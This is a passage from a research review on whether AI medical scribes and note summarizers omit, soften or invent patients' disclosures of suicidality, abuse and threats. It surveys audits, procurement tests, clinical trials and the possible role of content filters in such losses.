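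Another group contains 16 false denials, also from four consultations. One patient reported inflamed knees, the examination found swelling and redness, and the note recorded that the patient had denied both. A false denial of suicidal thoughts would be the same kind of error with much worse consequences, but the census includes no example.

The lack of a risk category is weak evidence about how scribes handle risk. None of the eleven targeted searches was for risk statements, and Fox and colleagues don't report how many of the consultations contained any. Their method also required at least ten similar findings to form a group, so three or four lost disclosures would have been among the 55 ungrouped findings or in a group named after something else. Fox and colleagues say that a type of error nobody looked for should be counted as unmeasured rather than zero. They have released all 618 findings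 with the supporting transcript quotations, so other researchers can search them for risk. Such a search would still miss any disclosure that the models overlooked or dismissed.

### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their result depended on the reviewer. They had Claude Opus 5 re-review the 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes. They changed the instruction but kept the model, notes, transcripts and settings the same.

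Under the original, strict instruction, the model had to reject an error if doing so was "at all defensible", and to reject it when in doubt. Paraphrase, clinical synonyms, documentation conventions, justified inference and anything clinically immaterial did not count as errors. Under the new, lenient instruction, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model accepted 121 of the 1,295 errors (9.3%) under the strict instruction and 1,023 (79.0%) under the lenient one. All 902 changed verdicts went from rejecting the error to accepting it.

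The strictness of the review had just as large an effect on the results for whole notes. The strict panel of models found at least one error in 27.8% of the 115 notes, while the lenient review found one in 96.5%. GPT-5.5, working alone under the strict instruction, flagged 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5.

Neither extreme is the true rate. A physician on the team, who did not know which errors the panel had accepted, upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. This suggests the panel accepted few false alarms. But the samples also included 13 errors that the panel had rejected despite rating them highly important, and the two clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the strict count misses many real errors or clinicians tend to agree with whatever error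 they are shown.

The published omission figures look very different with this in mind.

| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with at least one omission | 18% |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with at least one omission | 15.4% |
| Biro and colleagues | Omissions as a share of all errors | 83% and 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Omissions as a share of all errors | 76.3% |
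| Kernberg and colleagues | Omissions as a share of all errors | 86.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Omissions as a share of all errors | 23.1% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Transcript sentences with an omission | 3.45% |

The panel's strict review is a more likely explanation for the 23.1% than a large drop in omissions among the scribes of 2026. The panel upheld only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and measurements and 24.6% of suspected fabrications. Reviewers can check a dose against the transcript, but deciding whether a missing fact should have been in the note takes judgment. Products also differ, since the same reviewers found shares of 83% and 54% for the two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested. The figures of 18% and 15.4% use the same unit and roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring, although one relies on physicians' memories and the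 other on models comparing a note with its transcript.

A fact in the wrong part of the note does not count as omitted. This matters particularly for risk, because "Thinks about jumping" would not be an omission if it appeared under social history, after housing and hobbies. GPT-5.5, one of the two models on the panel, later re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions, including some it had voted to reject, and attributed ten of the rejections to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. The strict panel also upheld only 4.3% of suspected cases of text under the wrong heading in the sample, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%.

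A ratio such as differential omission avoids part of this problem, because the same reviewer judges both the risk statements and the comparison facts. It works only if the reviewer's standard is equally strict for both. Suppose one note omits a penicillin allergy and another reduces "I keep thinking about killing myself" to "low mood". A strict reviewer would have little reason to excuse the missing allergy but might accept "low mood" as a paraphrase. The allergy would then count as omitted and the suicidal thoughts as kept, so the scribe would appear to handle risk better than it does. A reviewer told to watch for suicide could easily distort the ratio the other way.

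### What clinicians leave out themselves

Clinicians omit a lot when they write notes without a scribe. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), reports a comparison of 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts. The notes came from the same British and American collections that supplied most of the census, and researchers often use these notes as model answers when testing scribes. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, even though the instructions allowed for valid paraphrase. The British notes averaged 10.7 and the American notes 7.1.

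Of the 1,030 discrepancies in the 53 British notes, 574 were missing facts, or about 11 per note, counting trivial ones. Fox and colleagues graded 345 of the 1,030 as critical. The clinicians had also turned guesses into certainties, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

These figures don't show that clinicians write worse notes than scribes. The census had no clinician-written notes for comparison, and its strict panel never reviewed these 98. The lenient review of the scribes' notes found 8.9 errors per note, which is in the same range, but it followed a different procedure and counted some mistakes more than once. The check does show that a study should measure a scribe against the transcript. If the standard is instead a clinician's note that omits the patient's suicidal thoughts, a scribe that also omits them would not be marked down.

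Direct comparisons have mostly favoured human writers. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Reddy and colleagues in which thirty raters scored notes on five standardised cases from eleven AI scribes and eighteen people, without knowing each note's source. The AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, NYU Langone Health in New York piloted AI-written summaries of patients' stays on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents edited them less than physician-written summaries, but senior physicians found more inaccuracies in them.

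One study, however, found more psychiatric symptoms recorded in notes written with an AI scribe than in other notes. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two Massachusetts health systems. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to score each note from 0 to 10 on six groups of psychiatric and neurological symptoms. Notes written with an AI scribe scored highest on all six. For "negative valence", which covers states such as fear and loss, the average was 2.05 with an AI scribe, 1.79 with a human scribe and 1.57 with no scribe. Patients in every group had given almost identical answers on a depression questionnaire, so the AI group does not seem to have been more depressed.

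Length explains at most part of this result. The AI notes were about 1.7 times as long as those written without a scribe, but human scribes wrote the longest notes and still scored lower than AI. The result makes it less likely that AI scribes leave out emotional content in general, but it doesn't show whether they leave out suicidal thoughts. Castro and colleagues did not score suicidality separately, and they had no recordings to compare with the notes. A note could earn a high score by describing a patient's worry and insomnia at length, yet omit their suicidal thoughts. Serious symptoms were also uncommon in these visits, with only 5% of patients reaching the questionnaire's usual threshold for moderate depression.

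The questionnaire was the PHQ-9, on which patients mark how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered them over the past two weeks. The ninth is thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. One could measure how much risk clinicians leave out by comparing patients' answers on this item with their notes, but using the form may itself change what clinicians write. Castro and colleagues cite an earlier study by three members of their team, McCoy, Castro and Perlis (2025), *Estimating depression severity in narrative clinical notes using large language models*. It found that clinicians wrote less about depressive symptoms in their notes when the PHQ-9 was added to visits.

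One possible reason is that clinicians see no need to repeat what the form already records. As Castro and colleagues point out, they may well have discussed the symptoms with the patient without writing them down. For suicidal thoughts, the only record could then be a questionnaire score that the next clinician never opens. A scribe working from audio would miss the answer unless somebody mentioned it aloud, and a summarizer that received only the narrative notes would miss it too.

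The PHQ-9 is also an inconsistent standard for comparison. Ive (2025) examined the records of about 1,800 patients aged 6 to 24 at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, all with depression or a related mood disorder, and noticed "drastic inconsistencies" in how clinicians used the form and recorded it. If a record has no score, the patient may never have received the form, or may have completed it but nobody entered the result.

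Measuring how often clinicians themselves leave out suicide risk would require starting with patients known to have disclosed suicidal thoughts, whether on the ninth question or in a recorded conversation, and counting how many of their clinicians' notes mention the disclosure. The two sources would need separate counts because some patients mark the question on paper and then tell the doctor they are fine. In those cases, "denies suicidal thoughts" would be faithful to the conversation but not to the form. Neither Ive nor Castro and colleagues report such a count, and the check of the 98 clinician-written notes graded missing facts by severity rather than by subject. If a scribe were found to omit 30% of disclosures, these studies could not show whether the same clinicians would have omitted fewer when typing their own notes.

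## What studies found about suicidality, abuse and threats in AI-written notes

Few studies look directly at how AI tools handle statements about risk. Some describe what happened to individual remarks about suicide or self-harm, while others measured related information, such as mental health details of every kind. Most trials of scribes in psychiatry measured time saved and clinicians' satisfaction. Some tools left out patients' mental health problems, and some recorded suicidal thoughts that nobody had expressed.

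### Missing mental health details in Ontario's tests

The broadest comparison of products on mental health content came from Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, when it was drawing up a list of approved scribe suppliers. It gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings of a health professional talking with a patient. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, which had both advised on the tender, then assessed the notes the scribes produced.

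The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed assessors' comments on the 20 approved AI scribe suppliers. Seventeen of the 20 scribes (85%) missed key details about the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two tests. Six (30%) missed some or all of these details across both tests. If that means six scribes missed details in both tests and eleven in only one, 23 of the 40 notes omitted such details.

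That is far more than the 18% of notes in which physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study noticed any omission. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the scripted Ontario recordings included mental health problems, while many of the Californian visits probably involved none. The auditor also doesn't specify what the missing details were and never mentions suicidality. A "key detail" might have been a plan to take an overdose or how long the patient had felt low.

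The counts include only what assessors chose to write down, so they could miss some omissions. The auditor gives no matching figure for omitted physical symptoms, so we can't calculate whether the scribes left out mental health details more often. The only omissions the report describes are about mental health, which hints at such a difference. But the scribes made many other mistakes in the same tests, and 12 of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

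The tests probably overstated how well the scribes perform unaided, because suppliers received the recordings and produced the notes on their own premises. Suppliers signed a statement that nobody had edited the notes, but the auditor points out that they could have run a recording several times or altered the result.

Missing these details had little effect on the suppliers' scores. Note accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points in the scored stage of the tender, or about 4%, while a group of business criteria that included the interface, training and pricing was worth 28. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a bidder could get zero for it and still reach the 371 points needed for approval. The auditor recommended a heavier weighting, minimum scores and live demonstrations.

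Glauser describes two objections that Canadian doctors raised to the report. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped build a scribe, noted that the tests took place in 2024 and said models had improved a lot since. That is very likely true of the models in general, but it may not be true of mental health details. Supply Ontario could easily check by playing the same two recordings to the current products. The other objection was that doctors must review every draft. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared a scribe's draft to notes written by a medical student. This is a fair point about the finished record, but the Ontario figures are for drafts, and the approved products weren't required to make doctors confirm that they had checked them.

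### Suicidality in notes rewritten for patients

Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues studied summarizer-style rewriting of real psychiatric records, and theirs is one of the few studies to report what happened to the word "suicidality". They translated into English 63 notes by 19 psychiatrists at the outpatient units of a hospital in Brandenburg, Germany. A language model then rewrote each note for the patient to read. The researchers prompted it to use "empathetic language" and sensitive expression, and to include only information and judgments explicitly stated in the original. Three psychiatrists compared the versions.

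The model narrowed "No suicidality" to a statement that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". It also replaced the psychiatrist's conclusion with a report of only what the patient did or didn't say. Both changes make the note less reassuring, which is less dangerous than making it more reassuring.

In another of their examples, which is more worrying, a patient had been self-harming by taking paracetamol, which damages the liver in large amounts. The psychiatrist recorded an improvement in shorthand, writing that the urge to punish had disappeared and "no more taking Paracetamol". The model wrote that the urge had subsided and that the patient was "no longer taking paracetamol". This wording is accurate but omits the self-harm, so a reader would take the paracetamol for an ordinary medicine that the patient had stopped. A doctor who later prescribed painkillers for this patient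 would have no warning from the note.

Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues classed that case as an error of structure and syntax, and reported no omissions. They attributed the absence of omissions partly to a prompt that stressed keeping all of the original content, but their way of classifying errors probably contributed too. The paracetamol line would be an omission if a statement counted as kept only when the reader could still tell what it was about. However, the original was so terse that only a reader with psychiatric training would have understood it.

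The three psychiatrists found 134 errors in the 20 notes they all coded, or 6.7 per note. About half were additions, made up of 55 speculative statements and 13 cases of heightened emotion, such as turning "supportive conversation" into a "compassionate" one that addressed the patient's concerns. Fourteen errors, in 12 of the notes, were misread psychiatric terms, but the paper doesn't separate those about suicidality from the rest. The coders' agreement was also rather low (0.64, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.67), so three other psychiatrists might well have counted many more or fewer errors.

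The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current software. The examples are still useful as test cases, because any model that turns clinical shorthand into friendly sentences has to interpret the shorthand. A newer model would presumably interpret it correctly more often.

Softening may also depend on who the patient is. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Gemma, a Google model, played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it generated and summarized case notes. The affected words included "disabled", "unable" and "complex", which describe general need rather than suicide or violence. If the same pattern extended to risk statements, an average severity shift across all patients would hide it, because a small average could combine no softening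 for men with a good deal for women.

### More symptoms in the note, fewer diagnoses

Castro and colleagues compared American check-ups and found that notes written with an AI scribe described the most psychiatric symptoms, but those visits led to fewer diagnoses of depression.

| Visits | Depression code | Antidepressant prescribed | Mental health referral | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
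| AI scribe | 9% | 5% | 3% | 14% |
| Human scribe | 12% | 6% | 3% | 17% |
| No scribe, same period | 12% | 6% | 3% | 17% |
| No scribe, previous year | 11% | 6% | 2% | 16% |

After adjusting for patients' backgrounds and earlier depression diagnoses, the odds of any of the three were 17% lower with an AI scribe than without one in the same period (95% confidence interval 5% to 28% lower). Visits with a human scribe showed no such drop. Nearly all of the gap comes from diagnosis codes, since the differences in overall prescribing and referrals were not statistically significant.

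Castro and colleagues suggest that clinicians may become less active when software does the writing, and compare this to pilots who lose proficiency after years of autopilot. The study can't establish this, because the scribes were not assigned at random and the researchers had no data on individual clinicians. Doctors who took up AI early may differ from their colleagues in how readily they enter a depression code. Doctors may also be more likely to think about the code when they type a note than when they skim a finished draft.

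The symptom scores did not cover suicidality separately, and they took little account of the past because GPT-4o was instructed to judge symptoms "over the past 24 hours". Under that rule, the man with back pain, who attempted suicide by overdose at nineteen, should get the same score whether or not his scribe ever records the attempt.

The diagnosis figures suggest that a fuller note may not lead to more treatment. A scribe could record a patient's low mood in detail, but if the doctor enters no diagnosis, a colleague who looks only at the coded problem list would not see it.

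### Trials in psychiatric and emergency care

The trials of AI scribes in psychiatric clinics were not designed to test how scribes handle risk. In *Evaluating AI Ambient Voice Technology as a Documentation Assistant in Psychiatry*, Stanton, Aziz and colleagues (2025) gave a scribe to ten clinicians at a London outpatient clinic for children and adolescents, who used it in 351 appointments. The median time spent on paperwork fell from 27 minutes to 10, and the clinicians rated the AI-assisted notes as more accurate than the notes they wrote manually. The appointments were medication reviews for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, general medical reviews and developmental histories. None of these is meant for assessing suicidal thoughts, though such thoughts can come up in any of them.

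A larger second phase, reported in *Multi-Site Implementation of AI Ambient Voice Technology in Mental Health* (Stanton, Wong and colleagues, 2026), reversed the finding on accuracy. In this phase, 37 clinicians at three clinics recorded 1,085 appointments, half of them with a scribe. Paperwork still took 28% less time with the scribe. But 60% of clinicians were satisfied with the accuracy of AI-assisted notes, against 93% for manual ones, and 56% were confident in the quality of AI-assisted notes, against 100% for manual ones. Most of the appointments were part of diagnostic assessments for conditions such as autism, where small details of a child's history matter, which may explain the lower satisfaction. Neither phase reported what happened to statements about self-harm or abuse. Clinicians in child mental health services often hear such statements, so a third phase could easily count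 them.

*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* describes simulated consultations in Dubai in which eight psychiatrists used a scribe with a standard psychiatric template. The draft notes flagged topics the psychiatrists had skipped. One psychiatrist noticed that forensic history (the patient's record of offending and contact with the law) was marked as not assessed. The psychiatrists thought this feature would be valuable for risk assessment. A line reading "suicidal thoughts: not asked" would be far more informative to the next reader than an omission or an invented denial, but this depends on the template having a heading for risk.

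The Dubai scribe also left out humour and emotional support, and the psychiatrists approved of this. One gave the example of consoling a patient who had started to cry. Leaving out the doctor's kind words is reasonable, but leaving out the crying would remove an observation that bears on risk. The psychiatrists' enthusiasm is somewhat weaker evidence because they had never used a scribe before and always used it after practising on the same scenarios by hand.

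Emergency departments see many people in crisis, but research on AI scribes there has focused on topics other than psychiatric risk. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review of 27 sources, grouped its findings under comparisons with human scribes, workload and burnout, accuracy, pat
ient experience and consent, patient flow, and fairness between groups of speakers.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed the comments that doctors at a large US hospital system typed into their scribe's feedback box. The doctors used the scribe in 50,123 appointments and left 467 comments, of which 390 remained after the researchers removed groups unrelated to safety. Software sorted these into eight groups. The largest concerned medication errors (18.5%), and no group concerned suicidality, abuse or threats.

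That is not reassuring. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left any comment, and one of them wrote 151. One group of comments, about sleep medicine, seems to come entirely from a single specialist. Because the 390 comments were sorted into just eight groups, two or three complaints about a lost suicide disclosure would have ended up under a heading such as missing history. Dai and colleagues also warn that doctors may correct an error without reporting it, and doctors who never noticed a missing disclosure could not have reported it.

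Language models in related roles can identify a safety concern without following it up, a pattern worth testing for in scribes. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) examined a model that conducts the psychiatric interview itself. The model identified a safety concern in nine of ten runs but obtained further detail in only three of those nine. Clinicians identified a concern in three of six sessions and obtained further detail in two of those three. In six runs, the model changed the subject without acknowledging something the simulated patient had disclosed. One patient, asked about self-harm, said "I don't know...not really", then spoke of getting tired of everything. The model next asked about concentration. A clinician who got a similar answer in the same scenario stayed on the subject for six turns and eventually asked about means.

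Those samples are very small, and a scribe doesn't choose the questions, but the result suggests that noticing a risk and recording its details are separate abilities. A scribe with the same weakness would write "some suicidal thoughts" and leave out the tablets the patient had saved up, so it would score well on risk recall and badly on severity.

*Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) examined chatbots' answers to mental health questions and found that omissions clustered in prompts about crisis and suicidal thoughts. Longer, more natural stories and high distress were also associated with more omissions. The comparison with scribes is loose because the chatbots' omissions were missing advice or safety information, and a suicidal person's message may call for more of it than a question about sleep. Still, the findings suggest that a scribe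 tested on short, tidy scripts may look safer than it would with a distressed patient who takes ten minutes to reach their main concern.

### Suicidal thoughts and violence that nobody expressed

The best-known report of invented risk comes from a study of transcription tools that record social workers' conversations and draft the case notes. It was conducted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the social effects of data and AI. According to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law, researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. One reported that a tool had recorded suicidal ideation that the client had never mentioned. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, writes that "in some cases" such false warnings have appeared in official records, and that 85 local authorities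 now use these tools.

Interviews can show that an error happens, but not how often. They probably also make invented risk look more common than lost risk. A social worker who reads that her client is suicidal, and knows that the subject never came up, will notice and remember the error. If the tool leaves out a real disclosure, nothing in the draft will alert her. Parker (2026), writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice*, also says the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, provided there is proper regulation, testing and guidance.

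In Ontario, nine of the 20 approved scribes also put invented information in their notes when tested. Some notes recorded anxiety that nobody in the recording had discussed, and others added a referral for therapy. In Dubai, a scribe described a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it was not. One of Gülegen and colleagues' Berlin reports similarly overstated suicidality.

Of Ontario's 20 scribes, nine invented content and 17 missed mental health details, so at least six did both. A purchaser who sees a scribe flag suicidality where there was none therefore can't assume that it would catch real suicidality.

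Speech recognition can add violent content to a transcript before a language model drafts the note. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these fabrications, 38% were harmful, a category that covered violent content, false associations and false claims of authority. Fabrications were more common when a recording had long stretches without speech. This is concerning because people often pause before they talk about suicide or abuse, but the study examined raw transcripts from an older version of the software, not finished clinical notes.

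### Abuse, child protection and threats to others

The evidence on abuse and threats is weaker still. None of these evaluations counted how many disclosures of domestic abuse, child abuse or neglect a tool kept, and none counted threats. They do report errors that would be dangerous if they affected a disclosure or threat.

Attributing words or actions to the wrong person is the clearest example. A record of abuse is useless or harmful if it confuses who did what to whom. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues found ten attribution errors across eight of their 20 notes. In one case, a psychiatrist wrote in shorthand that a patient found it hard to set boundaries with her mother, and the rewritten version attributed the difficulty to the patient's father. In a note about a violent parent, a similar mistake could hide who the victim was or implicate the wrong adult.

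Scribes make the same error in live practice. Dai and colleagues analysed feedback in which 9.5% of the safety-related comments were about misattributed statements, confusion over who was present, or wrong past diagnoses. Some described a caregiver's history mixed up with the patient's. The 9.5% is a share of comments, so it doesn't measure how many appointments had these errors. They would probably affect child protection work most, where a parent or carer often does much of the talking.

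The closest measured case to a threat comes from one consultation in the census by Fox and colleagues. The clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly retracted it, but two of the three scribes recorded it as care that the patient had received. A scribe that made the same error with a threat would record a withdrawn threat as one that still stood. One consultation is very weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether scribes make the opposite error of recording only the retraction.

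The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews covered adult and children's social care, where abuse and neglect come up routinely. Auditing social care case notes against their recordings would be the most direct way to fill the gap, since a few weeks of recordings from one local authority would probably contain more disclosures than all the simulated consultations combined.

### Whether recording makes patients say less

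A scribe can also stop a patient from disclosing a risk. Comparing the note with the transcript would not reveal this, because the disclosure would be in neither.

Patients may not feel comfortable raising domestic violence, substance use or mental health while software records the conversation, according to a University of Edinburgh review of 27 papers on how health services are introducing scribes (Medical Economics, *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds*, 2026). The worry is plausible, since a woman whose husband reads her messages has good reason to wonder where a recording goes, but the reviewers did not measure it. Only 13 of the 27 papers were empirical studies, and the reviewers say that their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces.

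Figures on refusal are easier to find, and most are low. In the first London trial, three of the 351 patients or carers (0.85%) preferred not to have the scribe. Ogunyemi told Glauser that about one in 20 patients at his clinic opt out. Fewer than 10% declined in a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that Medical Economics cites. In a survey of patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, roughly two-thirds said they were comfortable with the technology.

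Refusals are a poor measure of how often patients withhold information. A patient who refuses the scribe can still talk without being recorded, and the doctor can write the note by hand. The greater concern is a patient who agrees to be recorded, perhaps to avoid seeming difficult, and then doesn't mention that her husband abuses her. Ian Pun, a family doctor in Ontario, told Glauser that he could recall only two patients who asked him not to use the scribe for part of a conversation because the subject was highly sensitive. He has no way of knowing how many others avoided a subject without telling him.

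Some patients may not know that they have a choice. In the Dubai simulation, only two of the eight psychiatrists said they had asked permission to record. An actor who had played a patient with depression said the character feared her in-laws would find out she had seen a psychiatrist. Another, who had played a patient with schizophrenia, thought such a patient might refuse a scribe. These are actors' impressions, but they suggest that a proper study should include patients like these.

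The opposite effect is also possible, and the Dubai consultations offer some support for it. Not having to type gave one psychiatrist time to ask about past trauma. The actors described more eye contact, and one said that a psychiatrist using the scribe immediately noticed that she was picking at her dress, while those who were typing took much longer. Many people find it easier to tell a doctor about violence at home when the doctor is looking at them. Using a scribe might therefore encourage more disclosures than it discourages, particularly from patients who trust their doctor and have nobody at home who might read the record.

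A clinic could find out which effect is larger by using the scribe only in randomly chosen weeks and giving every patient the same confidential form after the appointment, with questions about self-harm and safety at home. If patients who reported abuse on the form were less likely to have mentioned it aloud in the weeks with the scribe, the recording would be the likely reason.

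## Whether safety filters and harmlessness training cause the loss

When a note leaves out a patient's suicidal thoughts, nothing in the note shows why. One suspicion is that the software's own safety measures cause the loss. A developer trains a model to be careful about suicide and violence, a scribe company builds a product on that model, and the same caution removes or softens a sentence in somebody's medical record. For this to happen in a product that clinicians use, four claims have to be true:

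1. Safety measures react to words about self-harm and violence whatever the purpose of the text.
2. They react when a model summarizes a record as well as when it answers a member of the public.
3. The result is a silent omission or milder wording, and not only an error message that somebody would notice.
4. The problem survives in products with clinical instructions and filter exceptions.

For content filters, the first claim is partly right, the second is right, and the other two are plausible but unmeasured. For harmlessness training, there is little direct evidence on any of the four claims.

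### How a content filter scores a sentence

Most of the public complaints about filters and clinical text concern Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to companies that build their own software. Microsoft uses classifiers to grade text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). By default, it blocks prompts and responses graded medium or high. Microsoft exempts the speech recognition model Whisper, so the filter can't be the reason a disclosure is missing from a Whisper transcript.

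The grade depends on context as well as subject. Microsoft's definitions are longer than this, but these are the parts most relevant to a consultation:

| Grade | Self-harm | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Medical, educational or statistical mentions | Medical, educational or statistical mentions |
| Low | Personal experiences, including seeking professional help | Personal experiences, without violent intent |
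| Medium | Fantasies, wishes or personal experiences of self-harm or suicide | Threats and fantasies about violent acts |
| High | Instructions, methods and glorification | Planned attacks, extremist propaganda, references to stalking or domestic servitude |

By these definitions, a finished note should pass the filter more easily than the conversation it summarizes. "Patient denies suicidal ideation" is medical language and should be graded safe, which the filter never blocks. The man with back pain was describing a personal experience when he told his GP about the tablets. Microsoft lists personal experiences of self-harm under both the low and medium grades, so the default filter might let his words through or block the whole transcript.

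Some disclosures of abuse could score higher still. If a woman tells her doctor that a former partner is stalking her, her statement fits Microsoft's top grade as a reference to stalking and its low grade as a personal experience of violence. In the sexual category, Microsoft likewise puts "potential references to incest" in the top grade and personal accounts of sexual trauma in the low one. If the classifier assigns the top grade, even the most lenient setting available to every customer will block the text.

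### Whether filters react to clinical language

In practice, the filter doesn't always follow these definitions. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, a November post on Microsoft's support forum, described a documentation tool that worked well for doctors. When the company extended it to psychologists and psychiatrists, the filter kept blocking routine phrases such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied", "no self-injury intentions" and "patient reports past suicidal ideation". Müller had already loosened the settings as far as Microsoft allowed and asked for an exception.

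All three phrases are medical and should count as safe. A Microsoft staff member replied that the filter can treat such statements as unsafe because it can't inherently distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. The staff member didn't mention testing Müller's phrases, so the reply confirms that this kind of false positive occurs, but not that it occurred in this case.

The filter can also give different results for the same text. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering?*, described software that converted incident reports, some of which mentioned injuries, into structured data. The filter blocked the same prompt for suspected self-harm in about 60% of runs. The blocks stopped some weeks later, although the prompt, model and filter settings had not changed. A volunteer moderator said that Microsoft sometimes updates its filters without announcing the changes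 and publishes no log of them. A scribe could therefore pass a test and fail the same test a month later.

Forum posts are a poor guide to how common the problem is. Developers whose software works have no reason to post, and readers can't see what else was in the blocked text.

Measurements of general-purpose filters suggest that blocks are rarer than the complaints imply. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 counselling transcripts through three filters, five times each. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 2% of them and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, but about nine in ten of those flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial guidance. If a scribe company used Llama Guard with every category switched on, most of the notes it lost would be lost because a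 counsellor had given advice.

Kim and colleagues regard the low rates as a failure because they wanted filters to catch harmful remarks by therapists, but low rates are good for a scribe. However, the paper doesn't report how many sessions touched on suicide. If only a few did, the filters could have flagged most of them and still shown a rate of 2%. OpenAI's moderation filter is also a different product from Azure's, so the result doesn't contradict Müller.

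Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested filters on 1,800 simulated text messages, half of them from people in crisis. OpenAI's filter caught 42% of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged one of the 900 routine ones. NVIDIA's caught 76% but also flagged 24% of the routine messages, which covered topics such as appointments, insurance and test results. A filter that flags so many routine messages would probably block many clinical notes too.

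Results also depended heavily on the text. On a second set of 794 messages, OpenAI's filter caught 88% of the crises and wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. Most of the team works for Verily, a health technology company that built a competing filter, so the team had an interest in showing that general-purpose filters do badly. The routine messages didn't cover risk assessments, so the study can't show how often these filters would block "denies suicidal thoughts".

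Safety features in chatbots can be just as erratic. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which OpenAI's health chatbot showed its suicide-crisis alert inconsistently when users described specific plans for self-harm.

The first claim is therefore too strong. Filters sometimes react to clinical language about risk and sometimes miss an explicit statement from a person in crisis. If they cause losses in notes, those losses should be inconsistent and vary between products.

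### From answering the public to summarizing a record

Content filters score whatever text passes through them, and Azure's filter checks requests for summaries as well as chats. In *How do teams handle Azure OpenAI content filters for contextual sensitive content*, a developer posting as B.B (2026) describes building a tool to summarize meetings between support workers and their clients, including victims of crime. The filter could block a summary when the transcript mentioned past abuse, assault or self-harm, even though the meeting was held to discuss these subjects.

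Elhanafy (2025) described the same difficulty with a scribe in *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case*. (SOAP notes have subjective, objective, assessment and plan sections.) Elhanafy's software sent appointment transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. If the content filter scored a patient's words about violence or self-harm high enough, the run could end as "incomplete".

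Microsoft's guidance on its Copilot assistant supports these reports. If an administrator allows it, users can switch off "harmful content protection" for a single conversation and then summarize or analyse material "that was previously blocked". Microsoft lists content moderation, investigations, law enforcement and legal review as examples of work that might require this, but doesn't list health care.

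The effect of harmlessness training is harder to judge. Much of this training uses examples of people asking a model for help or information, whereas a scribe company asks for an accurate summary for a clinician. A model might treat that as a separate task and report a planned overdose as plainly as any other medical problem. But the transcript also contains a distressed person's own words, and training may have made the model more likely to use gentle, vague language after such words wherever they appear. Both are reasonable guesses, and deciding between them would require giving the same transcripts to versions of one model that differ only in their harmlessness training, which no study of AI-written notes has done.

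*Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* tested Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, on 2,075 constructed mental health questions. The model left something important out of its answers to 36.2% of the 163 questions about crisis and suicidality, compared with 11.2% of the others. At first, this difference looks like evidence that models handle suicide differently.

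That is a threefold difference, but the answers left out advice, such as crisis resources, rather than anything the user had said. Harmlessness training teaches models to give this advice, so it should reduce these omissions if it works well.

Topic also made no significant difference when the researchers compared failed questions with otherwise similar successful ones, but wording did. In 135 matched pairs, the questions with omissions were longer (21.6 words on average, against 12.9) and harder to read, and they had more ambiguous pronouns. Samples of this size could easily miss a moderate effect of topic. Still, a patient's account of a terrible night is often long and full of unclear pronouns, and a model could omit part of it for that reason alone.

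### Silent loss and visible failure

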